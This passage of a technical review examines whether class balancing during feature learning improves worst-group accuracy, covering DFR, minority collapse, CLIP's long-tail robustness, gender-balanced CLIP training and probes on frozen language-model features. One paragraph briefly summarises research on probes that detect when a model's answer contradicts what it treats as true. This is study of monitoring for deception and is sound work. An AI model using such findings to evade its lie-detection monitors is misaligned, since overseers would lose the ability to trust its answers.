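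They compared this method with DFR, and with a version that also uses group-balanced data but adjusts only how features are scaled and shifted inside the network. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent over five runs. HAM10000 is a medical dataset of skin lesions.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 67.3 ± 2.6 |
| Scaling and shifting only | 85.5 ± 0.7 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 53.6 ± 2.8 |
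| Features from all layers | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

Using all layers gained 2.6 points on CelebA and lost 1.9 on Waterbirds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, both differences are more than six times their standard errors, while the 2.4-point gain on HAM10000 is too small to distinguish from noise. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the earlier layers added only a little information.

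The last layer may have discarded less information than the gain on CelebA suggests. Part of that gain may come from the all-layer method's extra selection step and additional settings, which Hameed and colleagues tuned further. Izmailov and colleagues also reached 89.4% on CelebA with ordinary DFR, though with a different training setup.

All three methods started from ERM features, so the experiment does not show whether class balancing during feature learning would have preserved more information. The earlier DFR comparison gave no evidence that it would.

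### Minority collapse under severe class imbalance

The case for balancing classes during feature learning is stronger when several classes are extremely rare. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted that the last layer can then stop distinguishing the rare classes from one another, which they call minority collapse.

Their model treats the features of each training example as numbers that training can choose freely. With $w_k$ as the weight vector of class $k$ in the last layer, $W$ as the matrix of these vectors, and $h_{k,i}$ as the features of example $i$ in that class, the model minimises

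$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell(W h_{k,i},\, y_k)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of examples. Two limits stand in for weight decay. The squared length of the weight vectors, averaged over the classes, cannot exceed $E_W$. The squared length of the features, averaged first within each class and then over the classes, cannot exceed $E_H$. Each class is either common, with $n_A$ examples, or rare, with $n_B$, and the imbalance ratio is $R = n_A/n_B$.

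Fang and colleagues prove that the difference between the weight vectors of any two rare classes goes to zero as $R$ goes to infinity. The proof assumes the usual cross-entropy loss and at least as many features as classes. In numerical solutions of the model, the vectors merge completely at a finite ratio, which depends on the number of classes and on the two limits. The common classes dominate the loss, so the best solution uses the limited weights to separate those classes instead of the rare ones.

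In the model, the collapse affects the features as well as the last layer. Once two rare classes have the same weight vector, the features of their examples solve the same minimisation problem, so they end up the same. Retraining the last layer then cannot separate the two classes, as it could if only that layer had collapsed.

Fang and colleagues then trained real networks on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after removing images from some classes. With seven common and three rare classes, the weight vectors of a ResNet-18 merged at a ratio of 3,000 on FashionMNIST, where each rare class had two images left, and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, where each had one. Stronger weight decay made the vectors merge at lower ratios.

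Upsampling the rare classes pushed their weight vectors apart again. In the model, repeating each rare example $w_r$ times has the same effect as having $w_r$ times as many examples, so setting $w_r = R$ restores full symmetry. The next table shows how upsampling affected real networks' test accuracy on the rare classes, using FashionMNIST at a ratio of 1,000 with six images in each rare class.

| Network | Common classes | Rare classes | No upsampling (%) | Best upsampling rate (%) |
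|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 7 | 15.3 | 41.1 |
| VGG11 | 5 | 5 | 20.3 | 57.2 |
| VGG11 | 7 | 3 | 17.0 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 7 | 30.7 | 37.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 5 | 34.3 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 8.1 |

Fang and colleagues tried rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and reported the best test result for each network, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be in practice. A rate of 1,000, which fully balances the classes, never gave the best result. It should keep the weight vectors apart, but it also repeats six images 1,000 times, which encourages overfitting.

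This is the clearest case for some balancing during feature learning, but the scores are for complete networks, so they do not show whether retraining only the last layer would have done as well. Kang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-LT, where the class ratio is 256:1, suggest that networks can learn good features despite considerable imbalance.

Minority collapse is not a concern on the worst-group benchmarks. The largest class ratio among them is 7.85:1, hundreds of times lower than the ratios at which ResNet-18 collapsed. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments also have only one rare class each, so that class has no other rare class to merge with. MultiNLI has three classes, but they are equal in size.

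### Held-out examples that the last layer did not fit

Some benchmark results seem to show that the features lack something. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues continued training the last layer on the held-out MultiNLI examples with the highest loss, and it classified only 0.2% of those examples correctly. They attribute this result, and a similar one on CivilComments, to the features.

The low accuracy may instead mainly reflect short training. The last layer trained on at most 500 examples for only 500 steps, at learning rates of at most 0.0001, and started from weights that misclassified those examples. The standard version of BERT produces 768 features, and a linear classifier with more features than examples can fit any set of labels, except in degenerate cases. If the experiment used that version, the last layer could almost certainly have fitted the examples with enough training.

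Despite the poor fit, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI rose to 72.2% after this training, compared with 67.4% for the original network and 70.8% for DFR. The examples with the highest loss are also likely to include ambiguous or mislabelled ones, which a good classifier should not fit. Because the classes in MultiNLI are equal in size, class balancing during feature learning would have made no difference.

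### Unequal spread within a class

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues found a difference between groups that remains after class-balanced training. They fine-tuned small networks, using the class-balancing method that had worked best on each dataset, and measured how widely the features of each group spread around their average. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ examples, features $z_i$ and average $\bar{z}_g$, the covariance matrix is

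$$\Sigma_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(z_i - \bar{z}_g)(z_i - \bar{z}_g)^{\top}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1^{(g)}$, is the variance in the direction in which the group spreads most. LaBonte and colleagues compared the smaller and larger groups within each class $y$ by the ratio

$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1^{(\text{smaller group})}}{\lambda_1^{(\text{larger group})}}.$$

The ratio was at least one for every class on all four datasets, except in one of the three runs for the non-blond class in CelebA. The features of smaller groups therefore spread more widely, which LaBonte and colleagues call spectral imbalance. The class with the highest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, and on CelebA and CivilComments it did in every run.

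A wider spread can lower a group's accuracy even if the last layer treats both groups alike. Suppose the means of two groups are equally far from the decision boundary, at twice the first group's standard deviation. If the features are normally distributed, about 2.3% of the first group falls on the wrong side. If the second group has twice the variance in the direction of the boundary, about 7.9% of it does. In a real network, the direction of greatest spread may not point towards the boundary, so a high ratio does not always cause errors.

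The number of examples could also explain part of the difference. Estimates of the largest eigenvalue tend to be too high when a group has few examples and many features, as the smallest Waterbirds groups do. This matters less for CivilComments, where even the smallest group has more than 12,000 training examples.

Class balancing gives both groups in a class the same weight per example, so it does not directly correct a difference in spread between them, though it might reduce the difference indirectly. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same ratios in networks trained without class balancing.

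## Reusing large pre-trained models that were never class-balanced

A team that reuses a large pretrained model can fine-tune the network and refit the last layer on class-balanced data, but it cannot rebalance the data from which the model learned its original features. How much this matters depends partly on the kind of pretraining, because "never class-balanced" can mean several things.

### Which classes pretraining balances

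ImageNet-1K, the usual dataset for pretraining image networks, has 1,000 classes with roughly equal numbers of images. That balance does not necessarily carry over to the classes of a later task. If 30 of the 1,000 classes were landbirds and 10 were waterbirds, there would be about three landbird images for every waterbird image. If the later task is to classify hair colour, ImageNet has no corresponding classes.

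Balanced classes also don't prevent a network from relying on backgrounds. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gap, and pasted the object at various sizes onto either its own background or a random one. When the object was centred and took up a quarter of the image, a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images recognised 65.9% of objects on their own background and 46.6% on a random one. When the object took up a sixteenth, accuracy was 38.6% and 8.7%. These scores are for complete networks, so they don't show whether the features or the last layer caused the errors.

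Models that learn from images and captions, such as CLIP, have no fixed list of classes. Their training data come from the web, where a few subjects are very common and most are rare. BERT learns to predict hidden words, and most newer language models learn to predict the next word. Neither kind of training uses classes such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", so there are no classes to balance until someone defines a classification task.

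The benchmark networks all began pretrained, so their "ERM features" were partly ImageNet or Wikipedia features. The two-by-two test could not show how much this mattered, because pretraining was the same in all four combinations. Newer work often keeps these starting points. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses ResNet-50 and BERT.

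### Features that never saw the task

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues measured how much of the useful information was already present in pretrained networks before training on the task. They applied DFR to these networks with and without ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR, in per cent. The CelebA row gives the best result with fine-tuning and the best without, which come from two different networks.

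| Dataset | Network | Frozen pretrained features | Features fine-tuned by ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| CelebA | best ConvNeXt | 88.3 | 92.2 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 |

On Waterbirds, the larger network gained almost nothing from fine-tuning. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, so its pretraining labels already covered the core feature. CelebA is a better test of transfer to a new task, and there the best frozen features scored about four points lower than the best fine-tuned ones.

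The result on MultiNLI was the opposite. Fine-tuning added between 23 and 42 points, and the frozen BERT features were barely better than guessing among the three classes. A BERT that started from random weights and trained only on MultiNLI reached 45.4% after the refit, more than the frozen pretrained version. Pretraining still helped as a starting point, since fine-tuning the pretrained network gave 73.8%. The choice of pretraining text mattered less, since a BERT pretrained on multilingual Wikipedia reached 72.0%.

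One likely reason the frozen features are weak on MultiNLI is that the task depends on how two sentences relate. A feature vector can encode the subject and wording of both sentences without encoding whether one contradicts the other. Class imbalance cannot explain the weakness, since MultiNLI's classes are almost balanced.

The success of a class-balanced refit also depends on how strongly the features encode the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues measured this by training a linear classifier to predict the spurious feature instead of the class. On MultiNLI, the classifier's worst-group accuracy rose during fine-tuning from 69.9% to 83.6% with BERT-Base, but only from 66.4% to 68.3% with DeBERTa-Large. Fine-tuning can therefore make both the core and spurious features easier to decode linearly, and this helps a group-balanced refit more reliably than a class-balanced one.

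### Better pretraining compared with class balancing

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the network's initial weights. A randomly initialised ResNet-50 did poorly after DFR on Waterbirds and the satellite images. On CelebA, which has far more training images than Waterbirds, it still did worse than the pretrained networks, but by much less. Of the ImageNet pretraining methods they compared, ordinary training with labels was best, although methods that learn without labels came close.

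They then trained dozens of networks of different designs and sizes. On all the image datasets except the chest X-rays, networks with higher average accuracy before the refit tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after it. The relationship was nearly linear.

The next table compares the gain from a better pretrained model with the gain from class upsampling during feature learning. All scores are worst-group accuracies after DFR.

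| Dataset | Usual network (%) | Best pretrained network (%) | Gain from the better network | Change from class upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1 | 97.2 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| CelebA | 89.4 | 92.2 | +2.8 | −1.1 |
| Satellite images | 41.6 | 50.6 | +9.0 | −0.7 |
| MultiNLI | 73.8 | 84.8 | +11.0 | −0.4 |

The best Waterbirds network was a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22K and then ImageNet-1K, which explains why its score exceeds the 94.3% above. The gains are somewhat overstated because Izmailov and colleagues picked the best of many networks, and because design, size and pretraining data all changed together. Even so, the choice of starting model mattered much more than whether the classes were balanced during fine-tuning.

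These results date from 2022, and the networks are small by the standards of 2026. They support looking for a better pretrained model before trying class-balanced fine-tuning, but they don't show that the trend continues for models hundreds of times larger.

### Model size helps when the classes are balanced

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. Average accuracy rose with size whether or not they balanced the classes, but worst-group accuracy generally rose only with a suitable balancing method. With no balancing or the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell, with the largest drops on CivilComments.

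With suitable balancing, larger models gained up to 12 points in worst-group accuracy when they fitted the whole training set and up to 40 when they did not. MultiNLI needs no class balancing, and BERT never fitted all of the MultiNLI training data. On CivilComments, by contrast, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit every example. More parameters can help a network learn the task but also make it easier to memorise rare examples.

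LaBonte and colleagues also repeated an earlier ResNet experiment that had used no class balancing and found little benefit from larger models. They trained either the whole network or only a linear probe, which is a new last layer on frozen pretrained features. On Waterbirds, class balancing considerably increased the benefit of larger models in both cases. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at all model sizes but did not change the trend with size.

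Of these experiments, the linear probe comes closest to reusing a frozen model, since its features come from ImageNet alone. Its results support balancing the classes when training the last layer. However, it doesn't compare balanced with unbalanced pretraining, and the ResNets were all pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes are evenly sized. Models trained on captions provide better evidence about features learned from unbalanced data.

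### How caption matching reduces the effect of imbalance

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. During training, it receives a batch of images with their captions and learns to match them. If $z^v$ is the feature vector of an image and $z^t_k$ that of caption $k$, the probability it gives to that caption is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\langle z^v, z^t_k\rangle/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle z^v, z^t_j\rangle/T}},$$

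where $T$ is a learned constant and the sum runs over the captions in the batch. To classify an image without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the most probable one. The caption features then play the part of the last layer's weights.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted how often ImageNet classes occur in several web-scale collections of captioned images. The frequencies were extremely unequal, and the same classes tended to be rare in every collection. Yet CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on the class's frequency than an ordinary classifier's accuracy did, and how often CLIP predicted a class was almost unrelated to how often the class occurred in the data.

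Part of the explanation is that CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch. Suppose that one image in 100,000 shows a rare bird. An ordinary classifier always includes a class for that bird, so 99,999 images push the class's score down for every one that pushes it up. In a CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs that includes the bird, its caption is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for 1,023, just as a caption about a common subject would be. Batches without the bird don't directly push its score down.

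To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that chose among a random subset of the classes at each step. The classifiers' predictions became much less biased towards common classes, and about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on captions that only named the class. Subsets of about 100 of the 1,000 classes worked best. CLIP's training task therefore already does some class balancing, so CLIP is not a pure example of learning without it. More descriptive captions and more data reduced the bias further.

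### Where unbalanced pretraining did harm features

Other experiments by Wen and colleagues are less favourable to unbalanced feature learning. In one, they cut the rare classes of a captioned version of ImageNet to one image each, or none. An ordinary classifier failed on these classes, and its weight vectors for them merged, much like the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues predicted. CLIP trained from random weights also failed on them.

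Wen and colleagues then replaced the classifier's last layer with fixed class vectors from the text encoder of a pretrained CLIP model, and trained the features to fit them. This alone helped very little. Accuracy on the rare classes approached that of CLIP with a pretrained text encoder only when the network also chose among random subsets of classes during training. They conclude that the features had remained biased towards the common classes. This is some of the best evidence for correcting imbalance while features form, though only for classes with one training image or none. They didn't refit the last layer on balanced held-out data, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy retraining it could have recovered.

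Wen and colleagues found a related problem in DINO, a method that learns from images without labels or captions. DINO assigns different views of an image to the same mixture of learned prototypes, which act somewhat like classes. When they pretrained it on LAIONet, an unbalanced collection of web images, the features transferred worse than those from ImageNet on 11 of 12 other datasets. Using a random subset of the prototypes at each training step recovered most of the lost performance.

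LAIONet differs from ImageNet in more than class balance, so imbalance may not explain the whole drop. But the recovery came from training on the same images with a different method, which suggests that the original method handled unbalanced data badly. So unbalanced pretraining can weaken a model's features even without class labels. None of these experiments measured worst-group accuracy.

### Balancing before or after image-text pretraining

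Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, compared early and late balancing directly. They balanced perceived gender and removed its correlation with occupation. This is not class balancing in the sense used above and is closer to group balancing.

Their algorithm gives each image-text pair a probability $q$ of staying in the data. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows a given gender and 0 otherwise, $\pi$ the desired share of that gender, and $y$ an indicator for an occupation. The probabilities must satisfy

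$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\big| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\big| \le \epsilon_D,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition corrects the overall share of each gender. The second removes the link between gender and occupation. About 90% of the pairs remained.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained CLIP models on a billion pairs and switched between the original and the balanced data partway through. Some models saw balanced data only in the first 10% or 90% of training, others only in the last 10% or 90%. They then measured two kinds of bias:

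- Representation bias is a general preference for one gender. They measured it by asking the model to choose between "man" and "woman" for ordinary ImageNet photographs.
- Association bias is a link between gender and occupation. They measured it by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to each occupation for images of men and of women.

Representation bias depended mainly on the data the model saw last. Most of it disappeared even if only the final 10% of training used balanced data, and it came back just as quickly when training ended on the original data. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing from the start.

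The contrast resembles the difference between class frequency and a spurious correlation, since a new intercept can correct only the first. But the result does not contradict the success of DFR, which freezes the features and fits a new last layer for one task, because the late stage here continued to train both halves of CLIP on general web data. The measures also compare average probabilities, and a model can improve on them without becoming more accurate on its worst group.

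Balancing from the start did not eliminate association bias either. With SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained on ten billion pairs from a higher-quality collection and measured the largest gender gap over all occupations, in percentage points:

| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

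The gap shrank by between 12% and 28%. General performance did not decline, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the earlier CLIP models, balancing had improved classification but worsened image-caption matching, probably because it removed pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but common in the matching tests.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also explain why Byrd and Lipton's objection, that importance weights lose their effect over long training, may not apply to pretraining. A model that passes only a few times over billions of pairs never fits them all, so changing their relative frequency can have a lasting effect.

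### A balanced last layer on frozen CLIP features

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* uses real classes to test balancing after pretraining. It adapts a CLIP model to ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, usually with Menon and colleagues' logit-adjusted loss. In the table, "light fine-tuning" means training small added modules and the last layer while leaving almost all of the original weights unchanged. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

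| Method | ImageNet-LT, all | ImageNet-LT, head | ImageNet-LT, tail | Places-LT, all | Places-LT, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 69.2 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 45.9 |
| Last layer only | 74.4 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| Whole network | 74.4 | 82.2 | 53.8 | 47.2 | 36.2 |
| Light fine-tuning | 78.3 | 81.3 | 73.4 | 52.2 | 50.9 |

Fine-tuning the whole network lowered tail accuracy on ImageNet-LT by about 14 points compared with zero-shot CLIP, even though the loss corrected for class frequency. Fine-tuning had changed the features of the few tail training images in ways that did not generalize to new images. Freezing the features avoided this problem, and adjusting the features slightly worked even better.

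Balancing the last layer has an even larger effect than the table shows. In a separate comparison, a last layer trained with the ordinary loss on the same kind of frozen features reached 13.8% on the tail classes of ImageNet-LT and 7.5% on those of Places-LT. The table's last-layer results, 68.0% and 48.2%, also benefited from starting with caption features and averaging predictions over several versions of each test image, but balancing probably accounts for most of the difference. With light fine-tuning, switching to the balanced loss alone raised tail accuracy from 33.7% to 61.7% on ImageNet-LT and from 16.4% to 40.5% on Places-LT, while head accuracy fell by five points on each.

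These results strongly support balancing only after pretraining. CLIP was pretrained on unbalanced web data, yet its features supported good accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 labelled images in the new task. However, ImageNet-LT's tail was created by removing images, so a class that is rare there may be common on the web. On iNaturalist 2018, which covers thousands of species, zero-shot CLIP did poorly, but light fine-tuning with a balanced loss reached 79.1% accuracy. Pretraining can make up for a shortage of labelled examples only if it has taught the model something about the class.

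The experiments measured performance by class, not by group, so they don't show whether a class-balanced last layer on CLIP features would rely on a spurious feature, as one does with a ResNet-50 on CelebA.

### Classifiers on frozen language-model features

For language models, the closest equivalent of last-layer retraining is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal features as input. Recent work shows that frozen features can hold useful information, but that a probe can easily rely on the wrong information in them.

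*Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on the frozen features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B to predict which kinds of capability a user's query requires. The probes got all three parts of the answer right for 94.0% of ordinary test queries but only 60.5% of queries with misleading wording. With Qwen 3 8B, the scores were 92.5% and 62.3%. A classifier that only counted words fell further, from 83.3% to 38.6%, so the frozen features contained more than surface wording.

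*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that grade the proficiency of language learners. The probes tended to rely on the language and topic of a text, and did worse on collections of texts they had not been trained on. The average over several kinds of probe was slightly better with a four-billion-parameter model than with an eight-billion-parameter one, but one kind that performed badly accounted for the difference.

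Changing the probe's training data can help. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) trained a probe to recognise when a model's answer contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. In ordinary training data, truthful answers usually also follow the instructions, so a probe can learn to detect compliance instead of truth. When the training data also included examples in which truth and compliance conflict, a probe on the frozen features of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached an AUC of 0.976 on a test on which earlier probes had done poorly. The AUC never fell below 0.90 on this model or on two Gemma models.

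This resembles the group-balanced second stage of DFR, because the added examples come from the groups that break the correlation. Shifting the intercept could not have achieved this, since it leaves AUC unchanged. The result suggests that a large language model's features can contain both the core feature and the spurious one, and that the data used to train the last layer determines which one the classifier uses.

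Studies that do report worst-group accuracy mostly use older, smaller models. *UNMASK* (2026) applied DFR to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model with improved pretraining. On CivilComments, divided more finely into 16 groups, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods compared, about 72% with either model. On sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI, it did no better than ERM. *UNMASK* attributes this to misleading sentence patterns that are spread across all three classes, which a new last layer cannot reweight. This fits the weakness of BERT's frozen features on MultiNLI, and means that for some language tasks the rest of the network has to adapt.

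No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested class balancing directly on a current large language model. To do so, one could freeze the model, train a last layer on its features with and without class balancing, and compare worst-group accuracy on a dataset such as CivilComments. This would take little compute, because each comment passes through the model only once and the last layer has just a few thousand weights per class.

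That experiment would measure the benefit of balancing the last layer. Researchers would have to run the full two-by-two test on such a model to find out whether balanced feature learning adds anything. LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 suggestion about language models is therefore still an extrapolation from BERT and image models.

### Text generation

The suggestion applies only to classifiers built on a language model's features. When a language model writes text, its last layer assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. These tokens are the only classes, and their frequencies are extremely unequal. Balancing them would make no sense, because to write English the model has to learn those frequencies, including that "the" is far more common than "zebra".

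A language model can also classify by generating an answer, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic" in reply to a question about a comment. A user with access to the probabilities of the two answers could add a constant to one answer's logit, as logit adjustment does. This would still not stop the model from treating the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

For longer answers, researchers change the training examples or the training method instead. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with three to 70 billion parameters on data where a spurious pattern occurred at a rate of 10% or 90%. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, with two methods that learn from judgments about which answers are good. At the 90% rate on one instruction-following task, average accuracy was 32.9% with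 supervised fine-tuning and 37.1% and 39.9% with the other two methods. The method that scored 37.1% scored 40.1% at the 10% rate.

Wen and colleagues suggest that models that generate text may be more sensitive to unbalanced data than models like CLIP, which choose among the captions in a batch. They cite other work in which a language model's performance on a fact depended strongly on how often that fact had appeared in training.
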